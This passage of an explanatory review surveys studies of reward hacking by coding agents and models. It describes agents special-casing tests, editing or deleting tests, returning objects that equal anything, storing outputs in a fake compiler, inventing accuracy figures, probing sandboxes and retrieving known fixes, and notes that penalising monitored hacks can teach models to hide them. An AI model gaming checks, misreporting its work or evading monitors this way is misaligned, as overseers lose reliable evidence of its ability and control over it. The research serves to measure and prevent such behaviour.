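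Larger models have learned to hack in more realistic settings. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a frontier reasoning model that OpenAI trained on agentic coding tasks. The model found ways to make the tests report success without solving the task, such as ending the program before a test could fail. Training is especially likely to reinforce hacks like this because they work on many tasks, whereas a correct solution usually solves only one.

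### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

Learning to hack can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about possible hacks, through extra training documents or a prompt, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to hack, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious requests and tried to sabotage code when working as a coding agent.

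Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented this spread, even though the model still hacked. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for something it has learned is forbidden also teaches it to disregard rules in general, and that giving permission prevents this broader effect. The experiment is weaker evidence about how often hacking starts, because the researchers gave the model the idea.

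Training a model's general character beforehand may not be enough to stop it from hacking. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow rules or hold certain values, then trained them on hackable coding environments. These versions still hacked on new tasks.

### Blocking and penalising hacks

A developer can also block an agent's access to the answers. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares training with and without such a block. The tasks came from real software projects whose fixes are public, and the team had removed each project's later history so that the agent could not read the fix. As the agent became more capable, it found other ways to retrieve the fix. The team then blocked commands that would contact the project's public repository, and told the agent which action was off limits. The team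 could not cut off the network entirely, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. When team members read the agent's work afterwards, they found that this hacking had effectively stopped.

Calculations about wrong code don't cover this case, because a retrieved fix is usually correct. But a pass is no longer evidence that the model can solve the problem, and training on such passes rewards the model for searching for a fix rather than writing one. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes similar look-ups when Qwen3-32B was trained in environments that still contained the later fixes.

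Blocking requires the developer to know the route. An alternative is to have a monitor flag suspected hacks during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) study this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The model receives 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that runs. The environment has a deliberate flaw that lets a submission replace the function that runs the tests.

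In early experiments with this environment, the model hacked in 0.09% of its responses before training and in about 79% after 200 training steps. A model that trained without the flaw hardly ever hacked. The experiments compared several interventions, with three runs of each:

| Intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Penalise hacks that the full test suite reveals | Almost no hacking, and no loss of coding ability |
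| Leave those hacks out of training | Hacking in 0.9% of responses |
| Penalise hacks that a probe of the model's internal activity flags | No run turned to hacking |
| Penalise hacks that another language model flags | Some protection, but weaker coding |
| Leave out hacks that another language model flags | Two of three runs turned to hacking |
| Tell the model during training to hack or just to pass the tests | Partial protection that varied widely between runs |

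The best monitor could run a complete set of tests that the model could not touch, a resource developers rarely have. The last intervention resembles the one that MacDiarmid and colleagues used, but they wanted to stop hacking from spreading to other misbehaviour, while these experiments measured whether the model still hacked once the instruction was removed.

Penalising the visible signs of hacking can teach a model to hide them. When Wong and colleagues later used ten runs per intervention and trained for twice as long, most runs with a penalty from a probe or a language model now ended in hacking. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the earlier probe was trained on examples of this particular hack and the later one on other tasks.

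Monitors with artificial, purely random errors gave better protection than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, so it cannot shift its hacks to the cases the monitor misses. Similarly, a test suite that catches 90% of errors gives little protection if the model can easily find the 10% it misses.

With a 90% accurate monitor of this kind, a hack earns 0.5 points nine times in ten and 3.5 points otherwise, or 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earned about 1.25, since the model was solving roughly 35% of the problems when hacking would otherwise have taken over. On harder problems, an honest attempt earns less, while a hack still averages 0.8. Adding easier problems to the training set reduced hacking both with and without a monitor.

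## How do coding agents pass visible tests without meeting the specification?

A coding agent that can run the tests while it works knows exactly what they check. The most direct way to exploit this is special-casing, though it rarely looks as bare as a list of leap years. More often, the generator writes a general rule that doesn't quite work and then patches it for the tests that fail:

```python
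def count_words(text):
    if text == "two  spaces":
        return 2
    return text.count(" ") + 1
```

The last line counts spaces and adds one, which gives the correct word count only if a single space separates the words. When a visible test used a double space, the generator hard-coded the answer for that input instead of correcting the rule. Any other text with a double space still gets the wrong count, and a held-out test will reveal the fault only if it includes such text.

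Agents also build features in isolation. A calendar program might store events and convert time zones correctly, and pass a test for each, but lose the time zone when someone moves an event. Other agents leave the program wrong and interfere with the testing. They edit an expected answer, delete a failing test, change the script that runs the tests, or return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

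An agent could easily produce the faulty calendar through an oversight, but it can't rewrite a test that way. Studies of gaming differ in which of these behaviours they count, so their rates are hard to compare.

### Features that work only one at a time

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks. The smallest was a parser for the data format JSON, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest was an operating system kernel with about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification, some skeleton code and visible tests that each exercised one feature. The held-out tests combined the same features, as a real user would. The reference solutions passed both suites. The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

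Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode (with various models) about 2,000 times in total. A search program ran each agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to develop further. In most settings, the agents' pass rates were close to 100% on visible tests but varied widely on held-out tests. Claude Code's pass rate, for example, was on average roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on held-out tests than on visible ones, depending on the search method.

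The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, however (R² = 0.21). One likely reason for the larger gaps is that features can interact in many more ways in larger programs, while the visible suites hardly grew, averaging 53 tests for the shortest group of tasks and 54 for the longest.

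One of the larger tasks was to build a SQL database. Agents often wrote separate code for joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. Each piece passed its own tests. But a query that joined employees to departments and then grouped the results by department failed, because the grouping code couldn't find columns from the join. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

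The most extreme case came from the task of writing a compiler for the language C, which translates source code into a program the computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler:

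| Version | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of stored outputs, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The search program kept the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. The two versions are a hackable pair, as Skalse and colleagues defined the term.

Letting the agents work longer did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. More and more of their changes made the code faster in isolation, but far fewer sped up the full workloads it was part of. The difference between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

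### Does the gap measure gaming or inability?

*SpecBench* treats any gap above zero between visible and held-out pass rates as reward hacking, but an honest agent can produce a large gap by being less capable. Suppose two honest agents each fix every visible failure, so both pass all the visible tests. In a new context, one agent's features still work 95% of the time and the other's 80%. If each held-out test combines four features and faults are independent, the agents pass 81% and 41% of these tests, leaving gaps of 19 and 59 points.

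The results fit this explanation fairly well. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had larger gaps but passed almost the same share of visible tests as stronger models. Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs and found few deliberate exploits. Most of the faulty programs missed edge cases or had features that didn't work together, and the researchers acknowledge that isolated features are not deliberate gaming.

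Zhao and colleagues also tested Anthropic's C compiler, de Moura's example of overfitting. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Its developers had never used SpecBench's tests, so gaming them cannot explain the 14.5-point gap. In most of the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected. The developers had relied on an established test suite that contains only valid programs, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to optimising for that suite.

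A small gap can also be misleading. A program that fails every test in both suites has a gap of zero, as did some compilers that did not work at all.

To help separate the two explanations, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the held-out suite unchanged. If agents can combine features but had no reason to, the gap between the two suites' pass rates (Δ) should shrink. On the SQL database, it fell from 35 points to 9, or about one of the task's 11 held-out tests. On the C compiler, it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved. Inability is the more likely explanation for those tasks. Because inability can also produce a large Δ, it is a poor measure of how often agents game their tests, though it is still useful for measuring how far a visible pass rate overstates a program's quality.

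### When the tests contradict the specification

To remove honest success from the picture, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave agents tasks that no correct program could pass. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways. The leap-year example shows both:

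| Version | What the tests require | Why no correct program passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | 1900 is a leap year | The specification says it is not |
| Conflicting | 1900 is a leap year, and 1900 is not a leap year | No consistent function can satisfy both |

For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that the original fix failed the altered tests. A test that contradicts the specification could still be a clue to what the developers want, as with Excel's treatment of 1900 as a leap year. The researchers therefore told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty one, so any agent that passes has violated its instructions.

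GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48% and OpenAI's o3 passed 39%. Rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where the default set-up gave the model no tools. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks there.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 cheated in a wider range of ways, including special-casing, objects that distort comparisons, and code that counts calls so that it can return a different output for the same input the second time.

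Many of these agents solved the real problem before they cheated. The conference submission of *ImpossibleBench* describes a Django task where one test required a value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 implemented the feature correctly, recognised the contradiction, said it would not touch the tests and submitted its work, which scored zero. After five failed attempts with the correct solution, the model wrapped the value in an object that counts as equal to any string. In another case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed a faulty test against instructions and said so in its summary.

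GPT-5 changed course partly because the experiment normally required agents to keep working after a failed submission. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by asking for a person to step in, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. The option reduced performance on the ordinary tasks only slightly.

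Restricting access to the tests also helped. When agents couldn't see the tests, almost none of them passed the impossible tasks, but they also solved fewer of the ordinary ones. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and restored performance on the ordinary tasks. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing the tests, but it could not stop special-casing.

### Why held-out tests can add little

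Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, studied tasks that agents could usually solve honestly. They used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and put each one in a folder with its visible tests and the script that runs them, all of which the agent could edit. They looked for gaming in three ways:

- They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged programs that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one.
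- They flagged any change to the test files.
- They had language models read each final program and classify it as gaming, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

A heuristic here is a program that uses a real method but doesn't solve the whole problem, such as one that solves small cases and returns the most common answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues counted these separately, since a heuristic may be an honest best effort. They then reviewed the flagged programs by hand.

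These are the results for the 145 problems with sound tests:

| Agent | Stored answers | Changed the tests | Heuristic | Deleted the test script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 0% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 3.4% |

The other nine problems had tests that contained errors or accepted only one of several valid answers. On these problems, Codex stored answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Faulty tests can evidently lead an agent to game them, because a genuine solution may be unable to pass.

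Held-out tests were a weak detector of gaming and heuristics. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven of these were gaming and three were heuristics, but the other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every held-out test. At least two of its three programs with stored answers on sound problems failed the visible tests, so a search for programs that pass the visible tests and fail a held-out one would have missed them.

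One likely reason the held-out tests exposed so little is that they were a random sample of the same suite as the visible tests and so had the same blind spots. SpecBench's held-out tests exposed far more because they were a different kind of test from the visible ones. Held-out tests are still an easy first filter for blatant gaming, since no program with stored answers passed all of them on a sound problem.

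Checking for edits mostly caught Gemini CLI deleting the test script after its program had passed, probably out of a trained habit of cleaning up. The language model, GPT-5, did best, raising one false alarm on the sound problems and missing no known cases. But there were only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers had not read most of the programs that nothing flagged.

### The right behaviour in the wrong place

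Even a different kind of behavioural test won't help if the requirement concerns how the code is organised. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table in another web framework. The result had to be a library of components that other programs could reuse. Browser tests can only check components on a working page, so the 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that used the library.

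Ma and colleagues ran GitHub's Copilot agent with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5, three times each in three conditions. Agents with access to the tests could run them and see the name and result of each, but not the test code. The researchers then checked whether the page really used the library for four functions, such as sorting and resizing columns.

| Condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with an unused or missing library part |
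|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 148–189 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with a warning that the tests are an aid and not the goal | 161–222 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, without that warning | 221–222 | 5 of 6 |

In seven of the 12 runs with access, the agent had written some of the functions directly into the demonstration page. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the library and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a Claude run where the page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. In another GPT-5.5 run, the agent passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library, though it described standalone components in its final message.

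Ma and colleagues do not call this cheating or reward hacking, because the tests were fair and the agents did produce the tested behaviour. The tests also helped in one respect, since agents without them built proper libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. Building a new page on the delivered library, which is how the researchers scored the runs where agents had no access to the tests, would have revealed the problem. More tests of the original page would not have. The study covers one task and two models, so it can't show how common the problem is. The warning seemed to work in all three of Claude's runs but failed in two of GPT-5.5's three, and in the third the agent never ran the tests.

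### Reinforcement learning and hardened environments

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares models with different kinds of training on the same tasks. The tasks have several steps, such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up code, and each task has an honest solution. Software records what the agent does and flags six kinds of exploit. In one case, a model read the checker, saw that it never opened the file meant to contain a trained classifier, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures. The software also flags runs that reach a correct answer by a forbidden shortcut, so the rate of flagged runs is not an error rate.

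The rates for 13 models ranged from zero, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model. DeepSeek trained V3 further mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. V3's rate was 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%), compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0–18.5%). The gap appeared in all four groups of tasks.

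Reinforcement learning isn't the only difference between these two finished models, because R1-Zero also wasn't trained on examples of how an assistant should behave. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, and also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased gaming. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest. The Claude 4.5 models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so it evidently doesn't have to produce a high rate of gaming.

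Thaman then hardened the environment with changes that included stricter checks of each step, randomised intermediate results, protection for the grading files and less access to files the task didn't need. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The original environment followed common practice in public benchmarks, where the agent can often access the grading files, and was not deliberately weak.

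Every model's exploit rate rose on task variants that were harder to solve honestly but had the same openings for exploits. These variants had more data, tighter limits and extra checks. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant individually. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about what the same agent will do on hard ones.

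### Telling an agent not to game the tests

The evaluation organisation METR tried this in June 2025. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

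All the figures are multiples of five, which would fit about 20 runs per prompt. If so, the rise to 95% is only three runs and could be chance. The table is good evidence that none of these requests came close to solving the problem, but not that any of them made it worse.

Later results on whether prompting prevents this are mixed. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with the loosest prompt, which asked for a function that met the specification and passed all the tests. The rate fell to 1% with the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop if it found a faulty test and explain what was wrong. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents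 to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted work that they had recognised as invalid.

Asking agents to check their own work for gaming has not worked reliably either. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the appendix to *SpecBench* by prompting agents to do so whenever their score improved. The share of results that improved only on the visible measure fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics code, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimisation problems.

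The most effective prompt told the model exactly what to do when the tests were wrong. An agent told only not to cheat still has a failing test and no acceptable way to finish. Letting agents hand the task to a person worked similarly, at least for OpenAI's models.

### Do stronger models game more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally had higher rates, although newer Claude models had lower rates than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend over time, but did find a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable.

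Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies count. To game a test successfully, a model has to be unable or unwilling to solve the task honestly, try a shortcut and make it work. Greater capability affects each of these differently. Here are two imaginary models, with invented figures, that try to game a test only when they can't solve the task:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
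| Ordinary tasks it cannot solve | 60% | 20% |
| Unsolved tasks where it tries to game | 20% | 40% |
| Attempts that succeed | 30% | 80% |
| **Gaming attempts on ordinary tasks** | 12% | 8% |
| **Gamed passes on ordinary tasks** | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| **Gamed passes on impossible tasks** | 6% | 32% |

The stronger model is twice as likely to game a task it can't solve, but it tries to game fewer ordinary tasks because it gets stuck less often. EvilGenie and the Reward Hacking Benchmark count attempts, so they can show a decline where ImpossibleBench, which counts only successful attempts, shows a rise. SpecBench's gap also includes failures that involve no gaming, which become rarer as models improve. The table leaves out the shortcuts that real models sometimes take on tasks they could have solved.

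The same reasoning may explain why the studies found opposite effects of difficulty. Thaman found more gaming on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more in ImpossibleBench on tasks whose original versions were easy. On Thaman's tasks, extra difficulty makes solving the task honestly less attractive. ImpossibleBench tasks can't be passed honestly, and a model still has to get everything else in the task right before it can pass by cheating.

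A fixed benchmark also becomes easier as models improve. Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule out that gaming has moved to harder tasks. The figures for Claude are consistent with this. According to their summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a classifier flagged gaming in 14% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1% for Sonnet 4.5, on coding tasks chosen because they tend to elicit it. Sonnet 4.5's rate was zero on both EvilGenie and the Reward Hacking Benchmark. But in METR's tests of February and March 2026, as Rogero reports, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 tried gaming in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, one of METR's task sets. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

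Developers also change their training methods between models, so a trend across models can't isolate the effect of capability. The DeepSeek comparison suggests that training can make a large difference even when the base model is the same. A more informative study would give one model tasks just beyond its ability and record its failed attempts at gaming the tests as well as its successful ones.

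Most of these benchmarks deliberately give agents ways to cheat, so their cheating rates don't apply to everyday work. The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring and review. Rogero reports that Transluce often found both, and judged nearly 2% of the sessions severe.

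## How do coding agents find the answer instead of working it out?

An agent can also pass by finding a solution that someone else wrote, and unlike special-casing, this shortcut can produce correct code. Suppose an open-source calendar project once treated 1900 as a leap year and later fixed the mistake, and a benchmark gives an agent the old code and the bug report. If the agent finds the project's newer code and copies the century rule from it, its function will be right for every year, so no held-out test or static analyser will find a fault. But the pass doesn't show that the agent could have written the function itself.

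A developer who only wants a bug fixed has little reason to mind if the agent looks up an existing fix, and searching for one is often a sensible first step. It becomes a problem when people use the agent's test score to predict how it will do on bugs that nobody has fixed yet. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent solves a test task with information it would not have in the real situation that the test imitates. In training contamination, the model saw the answer during training, whereas an agent can look up a fix that is newer than the model.

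### Where answers leak from

SWE-bench and its successors are vulnerable because their tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed. Most of these projects keep their history in Git, a system that stores every saved version of the code. To build a task, the benchmark's makers usually copy the whole project and reset it to the version just before the fix. Resetting doesn't delete the later versions, so the agent's copy may still contain the fix.

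*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes this fault in SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The software that prepared the tasks removed later Git history only from Python projects. When the researchers removed it from the other projects too, none of the eight models tested scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points. *SWE-bench Pro* had a similar leak. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that adding explicit instructions about Git raised the scores of all four Qwen models tested on that benchmark, even without internet access.

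An agent may also find the fix online in the project's public repository, in a newer release of the package, or on a site that hosts a copy of the benchmark. Evaluators may leave answers in files that the agent can read. CAISI discovered that its agents had found the solution to a security challenge in a configuration file.

In late 2025, CAISI searched its SWE-bench Verified logs for cases where an agent had successfully looked up the answer. The agents had internet access so that they could install packages, but CAISI found only two cases in 498 tasks, both by OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4 had viewed some later versions of the code, but not the fix it needed. CAISI gives the rate as at least 0.1% of its logs, because its search tool may have missed some cases.

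### The Cursor audit

Half a year later, an audit of a newer model found far more. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which sells a coding tool, examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its "Max" setting, on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. An auditing agent read the task and everything the model had done, without knowing whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known fix rather than working one out. In 57% of all runs, the model had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had searched the project's later history.

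Some agents inferred from their environment that a fix must exist. In a SWE-bench Multilingual task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the copy of jq on its machine was newer and worked correctly, so the agent went looking for the existing fix. Another agent found a web page that exposed the benchmark's hidden tests and reference fix. A third obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded an error message that the tests checked for.

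Cursor then ran the benchmarks again, but removed each project's history before the agent started and blocked all internet access except to a list of package registries.

| Model and setting | Benchmark | Ordinary set-up | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
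| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the ordinary set-up but by only 6 in the sealed one. More than half of the apparent progress therefore came from access to existing fixes. Sealing also moved Composer 2.5 from just above GPT-5.5 to just below it.

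Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, as an alternative built from private code. However, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor had no obvious reason to advertise that. Jain does not report comparing the auditing agent's verdicts with human ones, so the 63% is less reliable than the scores. The scores are also uncertain, because sealing may have cut off legitimate help, such as documentation, and the package registries that stayed open could still have held newer versions of the code.

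### How many tasks could the agent have solved anyway?

Looking up fixes raised the score by less than the 63% suggests. Retrieved fixes account for about 55 percentage points of the 87.1% pass rate, but sealing the sources lowered the rate by only 14 points. If the other results stayed the same, Claude Opus 4.8 solved about three-quarters of those tasks when it could no longer look up the fix.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark, reports a similar proportion. A frontier model had copied the reference fix word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). The paper also cites a larger effect from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the revision published in September, where blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

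Agents thus often look up answers they don't need. The drop in a benchmark score after sealing is more useful for interpreting the score, because it estimates how much the score overstated the agent's ability. The share of runs with retrieval shows how often the agent looks up answers, which matters more for training on the runs, as in the Qwen team's experiments.

How often agents look up answers varies with the model, the setting and the instructions. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, only 32 of its 642 runs contacted a site that hosts code, and 25 downloaded the task's own project. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the same tasks with the network closed, so it had little to gain from searching. According to Jain, attempts to retrieve fixes increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

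### Searching when the answer isn't there

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether agents would look for answers that were not available. The study used 20 tasks from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. Gui blocked the network, removed all later version history, and ran nine models three times on each task. The agents could not change files and had to propose a fix from reading alone.

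Nearly every model searched for the answer at some point. Gui sorted the attempts into three levels:

- At the lowest level, the agent used ordinary version-control tools to look for later versions that might contain the fix.
- At the next, it searched Git's internal storage for versions that the project no longer listed.
- At the most serious level, it left the project and searched the rest of the machine for newer source code or hidden tests, or probed the limits of the sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in.

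On all but two tasks, at least one of the eight models that Gui compared directly tried to find the answer instead of working it out. The two exceptions were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing label to an image format. More models generally tried to find the answer on harder tasks. But Gui measured difficulty by how much an agent's reward varied between runs, so a task that every run failed would look as easy as one that every run solved. The link is therefore with tasks that agents solve only some of the time.

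In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had to fix a fault in the Linux kernel's networking code. It wrote in its working notes that it was probably in a benchmark, that benchmarks often start from a copy of the whole project, and that the fix might still be there. It searched the history, Git's storage, the network and the rest of the machine, found nothing, and settled on its own fix. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg had fixed the bug and tried to download the newer code. When the download failed, it worked from the old code.

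Notes like DeepSeek's are good evidence that an agent was looking for the answer. Much of the other counted behaviour is more ambiguous. Gui's most serious level includes listing the machine's installed libraries and header files, which a programmer might do to learn how a function works, especially when unable to compile anything. Gui excuses such checks in one FFmpeg task, where a build failed to find a library and inspecting the installed packages was part of the job. The same excuse seems to apply equally to a Linux task about a package that failed to satisfy a dependency, but Gui counts package queries against the agents there. Gui's description of the prompt also mentions no rule against consulting newer code.

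The results show which kinds of search occurred for each model and task, but not in how many of the three runs. A model that searched in one run looks the same as one that searched in all three. "Nearly every model" therefore describes how many models searched at least once, and gives little indication of how often they did.

Claude Opus 4.8 made no clear attempt to retrieve an answer in its 60 runs. Its only flagged behaviour was inspecting packages in the FFmpeg build task. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor's audit found the same model retrieving fixes in most of its runs on SWE-bench Pro. The blocked network in Gui's test doesn't explain the difference, because Gui counted failed attempts too. Cursor used a maximum setting, different instructions and a famous benchmark, and its agents could edit and run code. Any of these differences might matter.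 The results suggest that a model's rate in one set-up doesn't reliably predict its rate in another. Gui did not test GPT models, because they don't work with the software that ran the agents.

Gui argues that searching is a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answers leaked. This is plausible, since the Qwen team's agent found more ways to retrieve fixes as training went on. But Gui observed only finished models and couldn't compare versions trained with and without leaks.

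### Blocking access or forbidding it

Evaluators can cut off the sources or tell the agent not to use them. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, compared the two approaches on SWE-bench Multilingual and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 newer tasks. They ran three open models three times per task, after removing later history from every project. Their prohibition listed the forbidden sources, including the project's online repository, cached copies and the model's own memory of the code, and warned that any violation would void the solution.

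These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on SWE-bench Multilingual. A panel of three language models judged whether each run had tried a shortcut, and whether the shortcut had helped.

| Set-up | Tried a shortcut | Passed with a shortcut's help | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet open, no prohibition | 90.1% | 72.1% | 89.6% |
| Internet blocked, no prohibition | 91.0% | 26.3% | 76.9% |
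| Internet open, shortcuts forbidden | 13.8% | 5.7% | 76.9% |
| Internet blocked, shortcuts forbidden | 13.2% | 6.6% | 79.0% |

Blocking the internet and forbidding shortcuts each lowered the score by the same amount, but only forbidding shortcuts made the model try them less often. The other two models followed much the same pattern. On DeepSWE, the models tried shortcuts in 55.5–89.1% of runs without a prohibition, but no more than 7.7% of runs passed with a shortcut's help. Since shortcuts helped so rarely, the agents probably tried them so often partly out of habit, as Gui suggests.

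METR's requests not to cheat had little effect in 2025. A prohibition that names each forbidden source is less open to interpretation, and the models were capable of solving most of these tasks without cheating.

The panel's results probably overstate how well the prohibition worked, however. Two of the researchers labelled 400 of Qwen's runs and agreed with the panel on 87.8% of attempts. With the internet open and shortcuts forbidden, they found a successful shortcut in 33 of 100 runs, while the panel found one in only 10. The sample favoured tasks where the outcome had differed between set-ups, so 33% is not an overall rate, but the gap shows that the panel missed many cases. When shortcuts were forbidden and the internet was also blocked, the researchers found successful shortcuts in only 11 of 100 runs, which is a reason to use both measures.

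Recall from memory is harder to prevent, because no sandbox can block it. When the internet was blocked but there was no prohibition, nearly all the successful shortcuts were fixes that the model appeared to recall from training. Ludwig and colleagues count a recalled fix as a shortcut if the agent acts on it, while Gui counts it as honest work. An instruction not to recall code may also change only what the agent writes in its notes. Qwen's pass rate rose slightly when the prohibition was added to the internet block, so either it had not needed the remembered fixes or it kept using them without mentioning them in its notes.

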